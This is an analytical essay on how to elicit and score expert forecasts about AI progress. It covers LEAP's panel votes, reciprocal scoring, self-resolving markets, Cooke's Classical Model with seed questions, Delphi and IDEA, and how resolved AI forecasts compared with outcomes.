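The institute asked about a vote because a vote produces a number to score answers against. If LEAP had simply asked how likely rapid progress was, people might still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened, and nobody could score the answers or pay a prize for accuracy.

Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, gave titotal a second reason. Even if a panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, Karger would still like to know what that panelist thinks the others will say, because this separates the panelist's view from the group's and researchers can reward it for accuracy. Karger also pointed out that several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so the mistake changed little overall. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought the mistake affected the question readers cared about most.

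The scoring argument is sound, but the argument about Bob is weaker. As titotal replies, one answer cannot separate a respondent's forecast of progress from their trust in the panel. A respondent who gives a 50% chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" may trust the panel completely and think rapid progress 50% likely, or may think that panelists choose at random.

The remedy in titotal's post is to ask the direct question as well. Respondents would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then say how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would recognize each scenario if it came about. The first answers could never be scored, but they would show what respondents believe. LEAP already includes questions that can't be scored. In the same wave, it asked how AI's effect on society would compare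 with that of past technologies, told respondents it would never resolve the question, and paid prizes for the best written reasons instead.

The extra questions would also show who had understood the survey. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to report it if it happens and 23% to report it if it doesn't. That expert should forecast that 37% of the panel will vote for rapid progress. Anyone whose answers are far from consistent has probably misread something.

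Letting the panel vote also creates a conflict of interest, because the voters are the forecasters. A panelist who predicted a large vote for "rapid" gains a little by voting that way. One vote among hundreds hardly changes the result, but many panelists could have the same incentive. The institute plans to reward honest voting with one of the methods described below.

### LEAP's vote on AGI

In spring 2026, LEAP asked about AGI in a better form. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probability panelists gave that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists also gave the year they would expect this if it happens. This is the second of titotal's three questions, so the answers are actual probabilities.

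| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The year is easy to misread, because it assumes that the vote succeeds. For a typical expert, the chance that most panelists will agree by 2050 is only about half of 80%, or 40%. Experts gave 2065 as the year by which there is a 75% chance, again assuming success, which makes about 60% overall. The year with an even chance therefore lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying medians gives only a rough figure, since different people may supply each median.)

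The announcement defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote gives a different definition, a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

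A system better than 95% of professionals in every office job would meet the first definition but not the second. One that beat everyone at most office work but failed in a single occupation would meet the second but not the first. The footnote also sets no limit on cost. The institute presents both as the definition it used, so a reader of the announcement cannot tell which one the forecasts refer to. This matters less for a vote than for a measurement, because the panelists will apply whatever wording the institute gives them, but forecasters still have to know which wording that will be.

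Someone also has to keep holding the vote. The institute planned to run LEAP for three years from 2025, but the scenario question needs a vote two years after LEAP is due to end. A question that stays open until 2100 needs a panel for another seven decades, and most of the people who would serve on it have not been born yet.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

If humanity goes extinct, no panel will be left to judge the question. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts that doesn't depend on the outcome. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes, which the organizer can pay within days.

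Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A forecaster who thinks the other group is competent and careful expects that group to find roughly what their own research found, so their best guess about the group's median is also their best guess about the true number.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can give the same answer without being right. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. To rule out the outcomes that take less effort, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know it, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same number.

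The last assumption is doubtful for AI. The XPT's superforecasters had months to think and argue, and their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed widely.

Paying people to agree can also discourage them from reporting knowledge that few others have. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, Lehmann (2024) describes a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is better off writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

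The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose everyone knows last year's figure, and each forecaster also has private evidence that deserves equal weight. An honest forecaster would report the number halfway between the two. But if everyone else does that, the other group's median will probably be only a quarter of the way from last year's figure to the forecaster's own evidence, so that is the best report. If everyone expects a quarter, the best report is an eighth, and so on until everyone repeats last year's figure. The model in Karger and colleagues' paper avoids this by assuming that forecasters start with no shared belief.

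In practice, they suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so anyone who has read it can expect the other team to know it too. They also suggest choosing forecasters with good records, keeping team membership secret to prevent collusion, and judging the quality of forecasters' written reasons.

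### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with questions about COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices that would resolve within weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, offered each group five $100 prizes, and also recruited 17 superforecasters. The error scores below use each person's middle estimate. A score of zero matches the control group's average, and lower scores are better.

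| Group | Who won the prizes | People | Median error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Five people drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Those closest to the real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the real outcomes | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than the control. A second measure, which added up how far each of a person's five quantiles was from the truth, slightly favored ordinary scoring. It deserves less weight because it penalized people for honestly giving wide ranges.

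Lehmann points out that this experiment did not test the method as proposed, in which two groups of equals predict each other. Members of the public predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably assumed to be nearly right, and the superforecasters were competing for accuracy against real outcomes. The experiment shows that people try hard when the target is a good forecast, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody's forecasts will ever be scored against an outcome, as would be the case with extinction.

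In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 possible policies. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting advice looks sensible in hindsight. But the method pays people to agree, so it will tend to produce agreement whether or not the estimates are accurate, and nobody can check the estimates for policies that governments did not adopt.

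Lehmann finds the evidence across the field sparse and generally weak, and does not yet recommend using these methods in science, policy or business, mainly because most are too complicated for respondents to understand. A reward cannot encourage honesty if people don't see how it works. Reciprocal scoring is among the simpler methods, but the LEAP case shows that even experienced forecasters can misread a question about other people's answers.

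*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends measures such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, as a supplement to ordinary scoring for long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score. Extinction is the clearest case. Lehmann notes that a reward due after a catastrophe is no incentive, so a forecaster paid only if the world survives does best to report zero risk. Under reciprocal scoring, the organizer can pay forecasters beforehand, which removes the incentive to report zero, but the method can't correct an error that both groups share.

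### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. Participants give their probabilities one after another. After each report, the market closes with some fixed chance, and the final forecast q becomes the stand-in for the truth. Nearly everyone who earlier reported a probability p receives a score of

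q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. If the market ends at 30%, someone who reported 30% scores −0.61 and someone who reported 10% scores −0.76.

A later participant knows more because they have seen the earlier reports. If I think an event is 30% likely, I should expect a better-informed person's estimate to average 30% too, because if I expected it to be higher I would already have raised my own. So my best strategy is to report what I believe. This handles the lynx problem better than reciprocal scoring does, because later participants can learn from an unusual report instead of just failing to match it. But it works only if they understand that the report reflects knowledge and not a mistake, and if enough of them expect the others to be honest too.

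Lehmann offers a simpler solution when an analyst can check even a few answers. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when forecasters know that the organizer will check only some of their answers, as long as every answer might be checked. If an organizer collects forecasts on whether ten studies will replicate, repeating one study is enough to give everyone a reason to be honest about all ten.

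AI Impacts could collect forecasts on all 39 of its tasks, then pick two at random and pay a well-equipped lab to attempt them for a year. That would cost far more than a survey, but the forecasters would be predicting the result of a test, so no panel would have to vote on what was feasible.

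## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, is a method for combining experts' judgments. The analyst asks every expert for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on the target questions, which the study is about, and on a few seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert's results on the seed questions determine how much weight their answers to the target questions get. The model is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data.

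### Statistical accuracy

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins, from below the 5% quantile to above the 95% quantile. If the expert's probabilities are right, the shares of truths in the bins should come close to p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) over many seeds. The analyst counts the shares that actually fell in each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures the mismatch with

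I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero when s equals p and grows as the two move apart.

Chance alone will produce some mismatch. If the truths for N seeds fall into the four bins independently with probabilities p, then 2N·I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, since the fourth bin's share is determined by the other three. The statistical accuracy score is the probability, under this distribution, of a mismatch at least as large as the expert's.

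Suppose in December an analyst asks three experts about ten numbers that will be public by March, such as the best scores on several benchmarks, the longest time horizon METR has published, and a company's quarterly revenue. Expert A has a fair idea of how uncertain these numbers are. Expert B underestimates progress. Expert C is cautious and gives intervals so wide that all ten true values fall inside them.

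| Expert | Truths in the four bins | I(s, p) | 2N·I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0.867 | 17.35 | 0.0006 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |

For A, each of the two outer bins adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) and each of the two inner bins adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), for a total of 0.044. Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89, and chance produces a mismatch at least that large 83% of the time. For B, half the true values fell above B's 95% quantile, where only one in twenty should, and chance almost never produces that.

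A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because each bin must hold a whole number of truths. The chi-squared curve is a poor approximation for so few seeds. An exact calculation would give A a score of 1, since no split of ten truths comes closer to p. The score also changes in large steps. If one truth moved from A's third bin to the fourth, the score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31.

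Hanea and Nane (2021) give an odder example in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Two experts state the same 5% and 95% quantiles on ten seed questions, but one expert's medians exactly equal the truth on four of them. The model counts a truth equal to the median in the bin below it, so this expert's four bins hold 1, 6, 2 and 1 truths and the score is 0.39, while the less precise expert scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to ignore such differences and treat any score above about 0.05 as good.

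### Information

Expert C passes that test easily while telling the analyst very little. The information score measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a flat one over the range of plausible answers. The analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the truth, then extends it by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the range can simply be 0 to 100. If rₖ is the share of the range that lies in an expert's bin k, the information on that question is

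Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ).

An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 on a range from 0 to 100 scores zero for information on that question, because those are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the flat distribution. The expert's overall information score is the average of these scores over the seed questions.

Suppose one seed question is about the best score on a mathematics benchmark. Expert A answers 30, 50 and 70 and scores 0.55. Expert B answers 20, 30 and 40, an interval half as wide as A's, and scores 1.16. Expert C answers 10, 50 and 90 and scores 0.04.

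Experts usually score well by giving a narrow interval, but a wide one can also score well. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 with one who answers 15, 17 and 75. The two score almost the same because the second expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the accuracy score times the information score, provided that the accuracy score reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff the weight is zero. If the three information scores above are typical of each expert's ten answers, the weights without a cutoff are:

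| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 95.6% |
| B | 0.0006 | 1.16 | 0.0007 | 0.1% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 4.2% |

B is twice as informative as A, but A is about 1,400 times as accurate, so accuracy determines the outcome, as the model's designers intended. Accuracy scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while the information scores of the 322 experts Hanea and Nane examined all lay between 0.25 and 3.81. Information therefore matters mainly among experts with similar accuracy, such as A and C.

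The cutoff is meant to encourage experts to state their real beliefs. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, proves that with a cutoff the weight works like a proper scoring rule in the long run, so an expert who states quantiles that differ from their real beliefs should expect to receive less weight as the seeds accumulate. The proof doesn't determine where to put the cutoff, so the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cutoff and keeps the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seeds.

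The analyst combines the experts' distributions by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they give each possible answer. Suppose a target question asks for the best score on another benchmark next year, and the three experts repeat the quantiles they gave for the mathematics benchmark. With a cutoff of 0.05, B drops out, and the combined distribution has a median of 50 and a 6% chance of a score above 70. With equal weights for all three, the median would be 39 and the chance of a score above 70 12%.

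Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the range. Hanea and Nane describe a study of melting ice sheets and sea level in which only two experts received any weight. Removing one of the zero-weight experts from the panel lowered the accuracy of the combined forecast from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Choosing the seeds

Good seeds test the kind of judgment that the target questions call for. Analysts distinguish them by subject, which may be the targets' own field or a neighboring one, and by whether the answer already exists. For a panel on AI capabilities in 2030, the choices might look like this:

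| Subject | Answer | Possible seed | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same field | Not yet known | The next time horizon that METR publishes | Best |
| Same field | Known, unpublished | The result of an evaluation that a lab ran last month | Reasonable |
| Neighboring field | Not yet known | Next quarter's sales of AI chips | Reasonable |
| Neighboring field | Known | How quickly car makers adopted robots in the 1990s | Last resort |

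Experts must not be able to look up the answers to the seed questions. When the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator to sit with each expert, in person or on a video call, while the expert answers. Experts need no supervision on questions whose answers don't exist yet, so such questions suit a survey like ESPAI, which thousands of people fill in alone. Most of the questions in AI Digest's yearly survey could already serve as seed questions.

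Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of at least a day. They say these numbers come from experience, and that nobody has properly studied how many questions experts can answer before they tire.

They also want the seed questions to have the same format as the target questions. Two studies found that experts who did well at stating quantiles tended to do worse at judging how strongly two quantities move together, so skill at one task may not carry over to another. AI surveys ask for the probability of a catastrophe, while the standard Classical Model scores quantiles. Cooke's 1991 book included a version for yes-or-no events, but few analysts have used it and it needs many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing both types in one study. The accuracy of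 a researcher's quantiles for next year's benchmark scores would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the same researcher's 5% probability of human extinction.

The answers to many AI seed questions rise and fall together, but the accuracy score assumes that they are independent. If a new training method unexpectedly raised every benchmark score in the same quarter, B's five misses would be closer to one mistake than to five. Ten outcomes that are all correlated at 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, as calculated earlier for sets of benchmark questions. Using 1.8 in place of N is only a rough correction, but it would raise B's score from 0.0006 to 0.37.

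Cooke defends the independence assumption as a standard that a study's sponsor is entitled to set. If an expert would widen the later intervals after seeing the first few true values, the expert's answers were not independent, and the sponsor wants experts who don't need to learn from the seed questions. That is a fair demand when the seed questions concern separate matters. But an expert who knew that benchmark scores move together, and allowed for it in every interval, could still fail badly in one unusual quarter. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking about quantities with different causes, such as a benchmark score, a chip maker's sales, the number of AI bills passed by US states and the share of companies using AI in an official survey.

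### How experts have done

Most experts fail the accuracy test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to child health insurance. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 on the test, although an expert with accurate probabilities would do so only about one time in twenty. Older studies had almost the same failure rate, 73% of 322 experts.

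Accuracy scores also vary widely within a panel. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the best score in a panel was usually at least 10,000 times the worst, and that most panels had one or two experts who passed.

These differences could still be noise, if experts do well or badly according to their mood or the luck of the questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each seed among the panel's members, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers. They did this 1,000 times for each panel. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy score should have been higher than in 95% of its shuffles for about 2.5 of the 49 panels. That happened for 20 panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences might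 be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

Averaging hides much of the experts' inaccuracy. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined forecasts from 74 studies, some weighted equally and some by performance, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. When one overconfident expert guesses too high and another too low, their combined distribution is wide and often contains the truth. Equal weighting is therefore a strong competitor to performance weighting, which has to be justified by how much it adds.

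### How much performance weighting adds

Performance weights will look good on the seeds that set them, so an analyst can hold some seeds back to compare performance weighting fairly with equal weighting. This is called cross-validation. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights on 80% of each study's seeds and scored the combined forecast on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible choice of the 80%, which is 45 choices for a study with ten seeds. Performance weighting had the higher combined score, accuracy times information, in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger collection of 2020, it scored higher in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it scoring higher in 42 or more would be about 1 in 5 million.

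Performance weighting beat equal weighting by producing narrower distributions. In the 49 studies, accuracy scores on the held-back seed questions averaged 0.54 for equal weighting and 0.43 for performance weighting. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly accurate forecaster would average. Performance weighting's information scores were about double those of equal weighting in Colson and Cooke's data, which more than made up for its lower accuracy scores. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

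A skeptic can object that these tests judge the Classical Model by the scores it was designed to maximize. The distance between a single best forecast and the truth is a more neutral measure, because the weights do not reward it. The 2019 paper uses it. The baseline is the equally weighted average of the experts' medians, which is what people usually compute when they ask experts only for a best guess. Compared with this baseline, the paper reports that:

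- the median of an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions was 29% closer to the truth;
- a performance-weighted average of the experts' medians was 43% closer;
- the median of a performance-weighted average of the distributions was 58% closer.

"43% closer" here means that the baseline's error was 1.43 times as large, so the error itself shrank by 30%. The journal version of 2020 has somewhat higher figures for two of the three methods. These are the reductions in error that the published ratios imply:

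| Forecast | 2019 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average of medians (baseline) | 0% | 0% |
| Median of equally weighted distributions | 22% | 32% |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 30% | Not in the main comparison |
| Median of performance-weighted distributions | 37% | 39% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking experts for distributions and combining them before taking a median, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights then reduce the error by a further 18% on the 2019 figures and 12% on the 2020 figures.

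One question from a study of food-borne illness shows how averaging experts' medians can mislead. The analysts told 48 experts that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and asked how many contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200, but the experts' medians averaged 533. A few very high guesses can pull an average far upward. In a combined distribution, the same guesses only thicken the upper tail, and the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

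The error comparison appears to use the same seed questions to set the weights and to measure the errors, which favors performance weighting. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis that measured errors on seed questions not used to set the weights. Across 75 million such predictions from older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. These predictions are far from independent, because they reuse the seed questions of 62 studies in every possible split.

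### The dispute

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method's weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and whether the weights help on questions that weren't used to set them.

The Classical Model's scores reward honesty only on average. An expert who is nearly certain of all ten answers could give narrow intervals around eight of them and deliberately miss the other two, one on each side, to produce the ideal 1, 4, 4, 1. A proper scoring rule applied to each question, such as the Brier score, would penalize the two deliberate misses. But Colson and Cooke point out that someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total Brier score after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The total therefore hides the forecaster's error about the coin, which a comparison of expected and observed shares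 of heads would reveal.

To test performance weighting on questions that weren't used to set the weights, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Other researchers repeated the exercise on larger collections of studies and got mixed results.

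Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and they show this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert seems to have done four times as well as the second. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst scores this forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse. Over ten tosses, the method makes the combined forecast look about 100 times worse than it is.

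The bias is real, but the example also shows how much one observation can change the weights when there are only ten. Colson and Cooke report that removing a single seed question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. The 2020 paper describes an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seeds, in which the analysts set the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received no weight with some sets and all of the weight with others. Cooke and colleagues concede that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

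Combining the best experts can also backfire. Hanea and Nane describe a defense study in which three experts tied for the highest possible accuracy score on 13 seed questions. The weighted combination of the three did worse than any one of them, and removing one particular expert fixed the problem. They suspect the cause is how the experts' answers were correlated, but say that nobody yet understands it.

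Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that unequal weights help much. According to *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), they argue that seeds mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so a person with modest knowledge and well-judged intervals can outscore an overconfident expert. They see no reason to expect this skill to help on the target questions. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to pick out people who judge uncertainty well, and he sees no reason why this ability should not carry over to the targets. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he also complains that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation ignored the public data on past panels. They replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in the subtitle that only experimental evidence can settle the matter.

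Cooke's argument is stronger when the seed and target questions are alike. The shuffling test shows that differences between experts persist from one seed question to the next, and there is no obvious reason for them to vanish on a target question about the same subject in the same format. The test cannot show that they persist when the subject or time scale changes, because every seed question could be answered fairly soon. An AI panel might reasonably use questions about this year's benchmark scores to weight experts' forecasts of next year's, but an expert who judges the next quarter well may have no special insight into whether people will control AI in 2060.

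*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024), co-written by a specialist in the method, also gives the critics some support. Across 6,761 expert forecasts, differences between questions explained more of the variation in scores than differences between experts did, and statistical accuracy was only weakly related to how close the point forecasts came to the truth. Weights based on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole distribution with the outcome, were competitive with the Classical Model. Nane and Cooke note that this score is less sensitive to a consistent bias in one direction. It would therefore penalize B less, since B's main fault was to expect too little progress every time.

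Analysts can use seed questions to check whether a combined forecast deserves trust on similar questions, however they weight the experts. A panel could publish equal-weighted forecasts along with their statistical accuracy on the seed questions.

### Discussion and revision: Delphi and IDEA

In the original form of the Classical Model, a facilitator interviews each expert alone, and the experts don't have to agree on their estimates. Experts and sponsors agree beforehand on how to combine the estimates, and Cooke calls the result rational consensus. Other procedures let the experts learn from each other.

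The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and Saeri and colleagues used it for their survey of 24 AI risks. Experts revise their answers anonymously over several rounds, and the coordinator then publishes the median or mean. Anonymity stops the most senior or most talkative person from dominating, and it lets people change their minds without losing face. A standard Delphi study has no seed questions (questions with known answers) and gives everyone equal weight, so it records the group's final view but does not test how well the group forecasts.

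The IDEA protocol adds conversation. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how likely the truth is to lie between the two extremes.
2. The analyst converts the answers to a common level of confidence and shows the group all the intervals without names. The experts discuss the evidence, the reasons for the highest and lowest answers, and what the question means. They don't have to reach agreement.
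3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates, with equal weights or, if the study included seeds, with performance weights.

The conversion in step 2 usually scales the interval in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert gives a best guess of 50 and is 80% sure that the truth lies between 40 and 60, the 90% interval becomes 38.75 to 61.25, because 10 × 0.9/0.8 is 11.25. Some researchers have used IDEA to obtain inputs for their numerical models of AI risk.

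Discussion is good at removing ambiguity, as it did in the OECD project. An analyst who only interviews experts separately might never notice that two of them had interpreted the same question differently. Hanea and Nane recommend a dry run with one or two outside specialists before any Classical Model study, which catches some of these ambiguities but not all. They also list the risks of group discussion, including group bias, dominating personalities, and the tendency to trust an impressive person on every subject. Discussion can also lead everyone to the same mistake, which averaging their answers cannot remove.

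An analyst can use seeds to tell which effect is stronger by separately scoring the estimates from before and after the discussion. If B widens the intervals and raises the medians after talking with A and C, B's accuracy score should rise on the seeds that come due. If instead all three move toward the most confident speaker, their intervals will narrow and more true answers will fall outside them, and the scores will show that the discussion made the experts overconfident.

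## What AI forecasts that have come due show

Several AI surveys contain questions that have since been resolved, so an analyst can use them as seed questions after the fact. They are a rougher test than the seed questions in a Classical Model study because the survey organizers didn't choose them to resemble any target question, and because some asked for a probability while others asked for a best guess.

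### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants in the XPT worked through 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of these had answers by September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the outcomes concerned the abilities of AI. Three were the best scores on written tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

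| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An outcome that a forecaster considers 10% likely should happen one time in ten, so no single row proves much. But both groups gave all four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters, despite their good records, were further off on each one.

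Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, because they expected faster progress in both fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the domain experts 0.60 million.

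Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The participants did more than guess, however. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

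The success of the no-change rule is a problem for using such questions to judge forecasts of risk. Every year, the rule predicts that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and so far it has been right. Even if the true risk were 1% a year, a forecaster who reported zero would have scored better every year so far than one who reported 1%. Seed questions about rare disasters therefore tend to reward low forecasts until a disaster happens.

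### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest found most of its 421 participants through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were people who already followed AI. About three quarters claimed professional or academic experience in the field, mostly of five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI set their median forecasts for the end of 2025 against the outcomes:

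| Quantity | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

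The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On Cybench the forecasters were 20 points too low, and Epoch AI noticed that many of those who explained their answers described how hard the test looked instead of extending its past scores. Unlike the individuals in the XPT, the median forecast in this survey would have beaten the no-change rule on six of the seven quantities. The exception was public concern, which barely moved. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a small round number for that question.

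The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion that AI Digest gave as a starting point used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. By that estimate, the outdated figure caused about two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in one year, while many participants had written that they expected it to double or triple.

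Participants could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between a third and two fifths of them gave a usable one. The share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and was about 77% for all 906 intervals across the seven questions. (Epoch AI probably counted the OSWorld intervals before correcting the OSWorld score.) The pooled result looks much better than the usual one in Classical Model studies, where most experts are overconfident, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment than it appears because all 906 intervals are about the same seven outcomes. For example, slightly lower growth at OpenAI would have put the true value inside dozens more intervals.

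Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual totals ran from about −6 to 2. The difference is well within chance. The survey had too few real skeptics to show that timelines don't matter for short-run forecasts. Only a tenth of the participants put HLMI after 2040, and someone who expects it in 2029 has little reason to disagree with someone who expects it in 2035 about next December's benchmark scores.

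### LEAP's first surprises

Few of LEAP's questions have reached their resolution dates, but some of its forecasts have already turned out too low, because a record can pass the forecast value long before the deadline.

The clearest case is a forecast about the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 33% for the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately afterward. A quarter of the superforecasters forecast 60% or more for 2030 and may still prove right. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's report makes the jump look less dramatic. When the panel was answering, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 raised the best single score from one problem to five, but the number of problems that at least one model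 could solve only rose from three to five.

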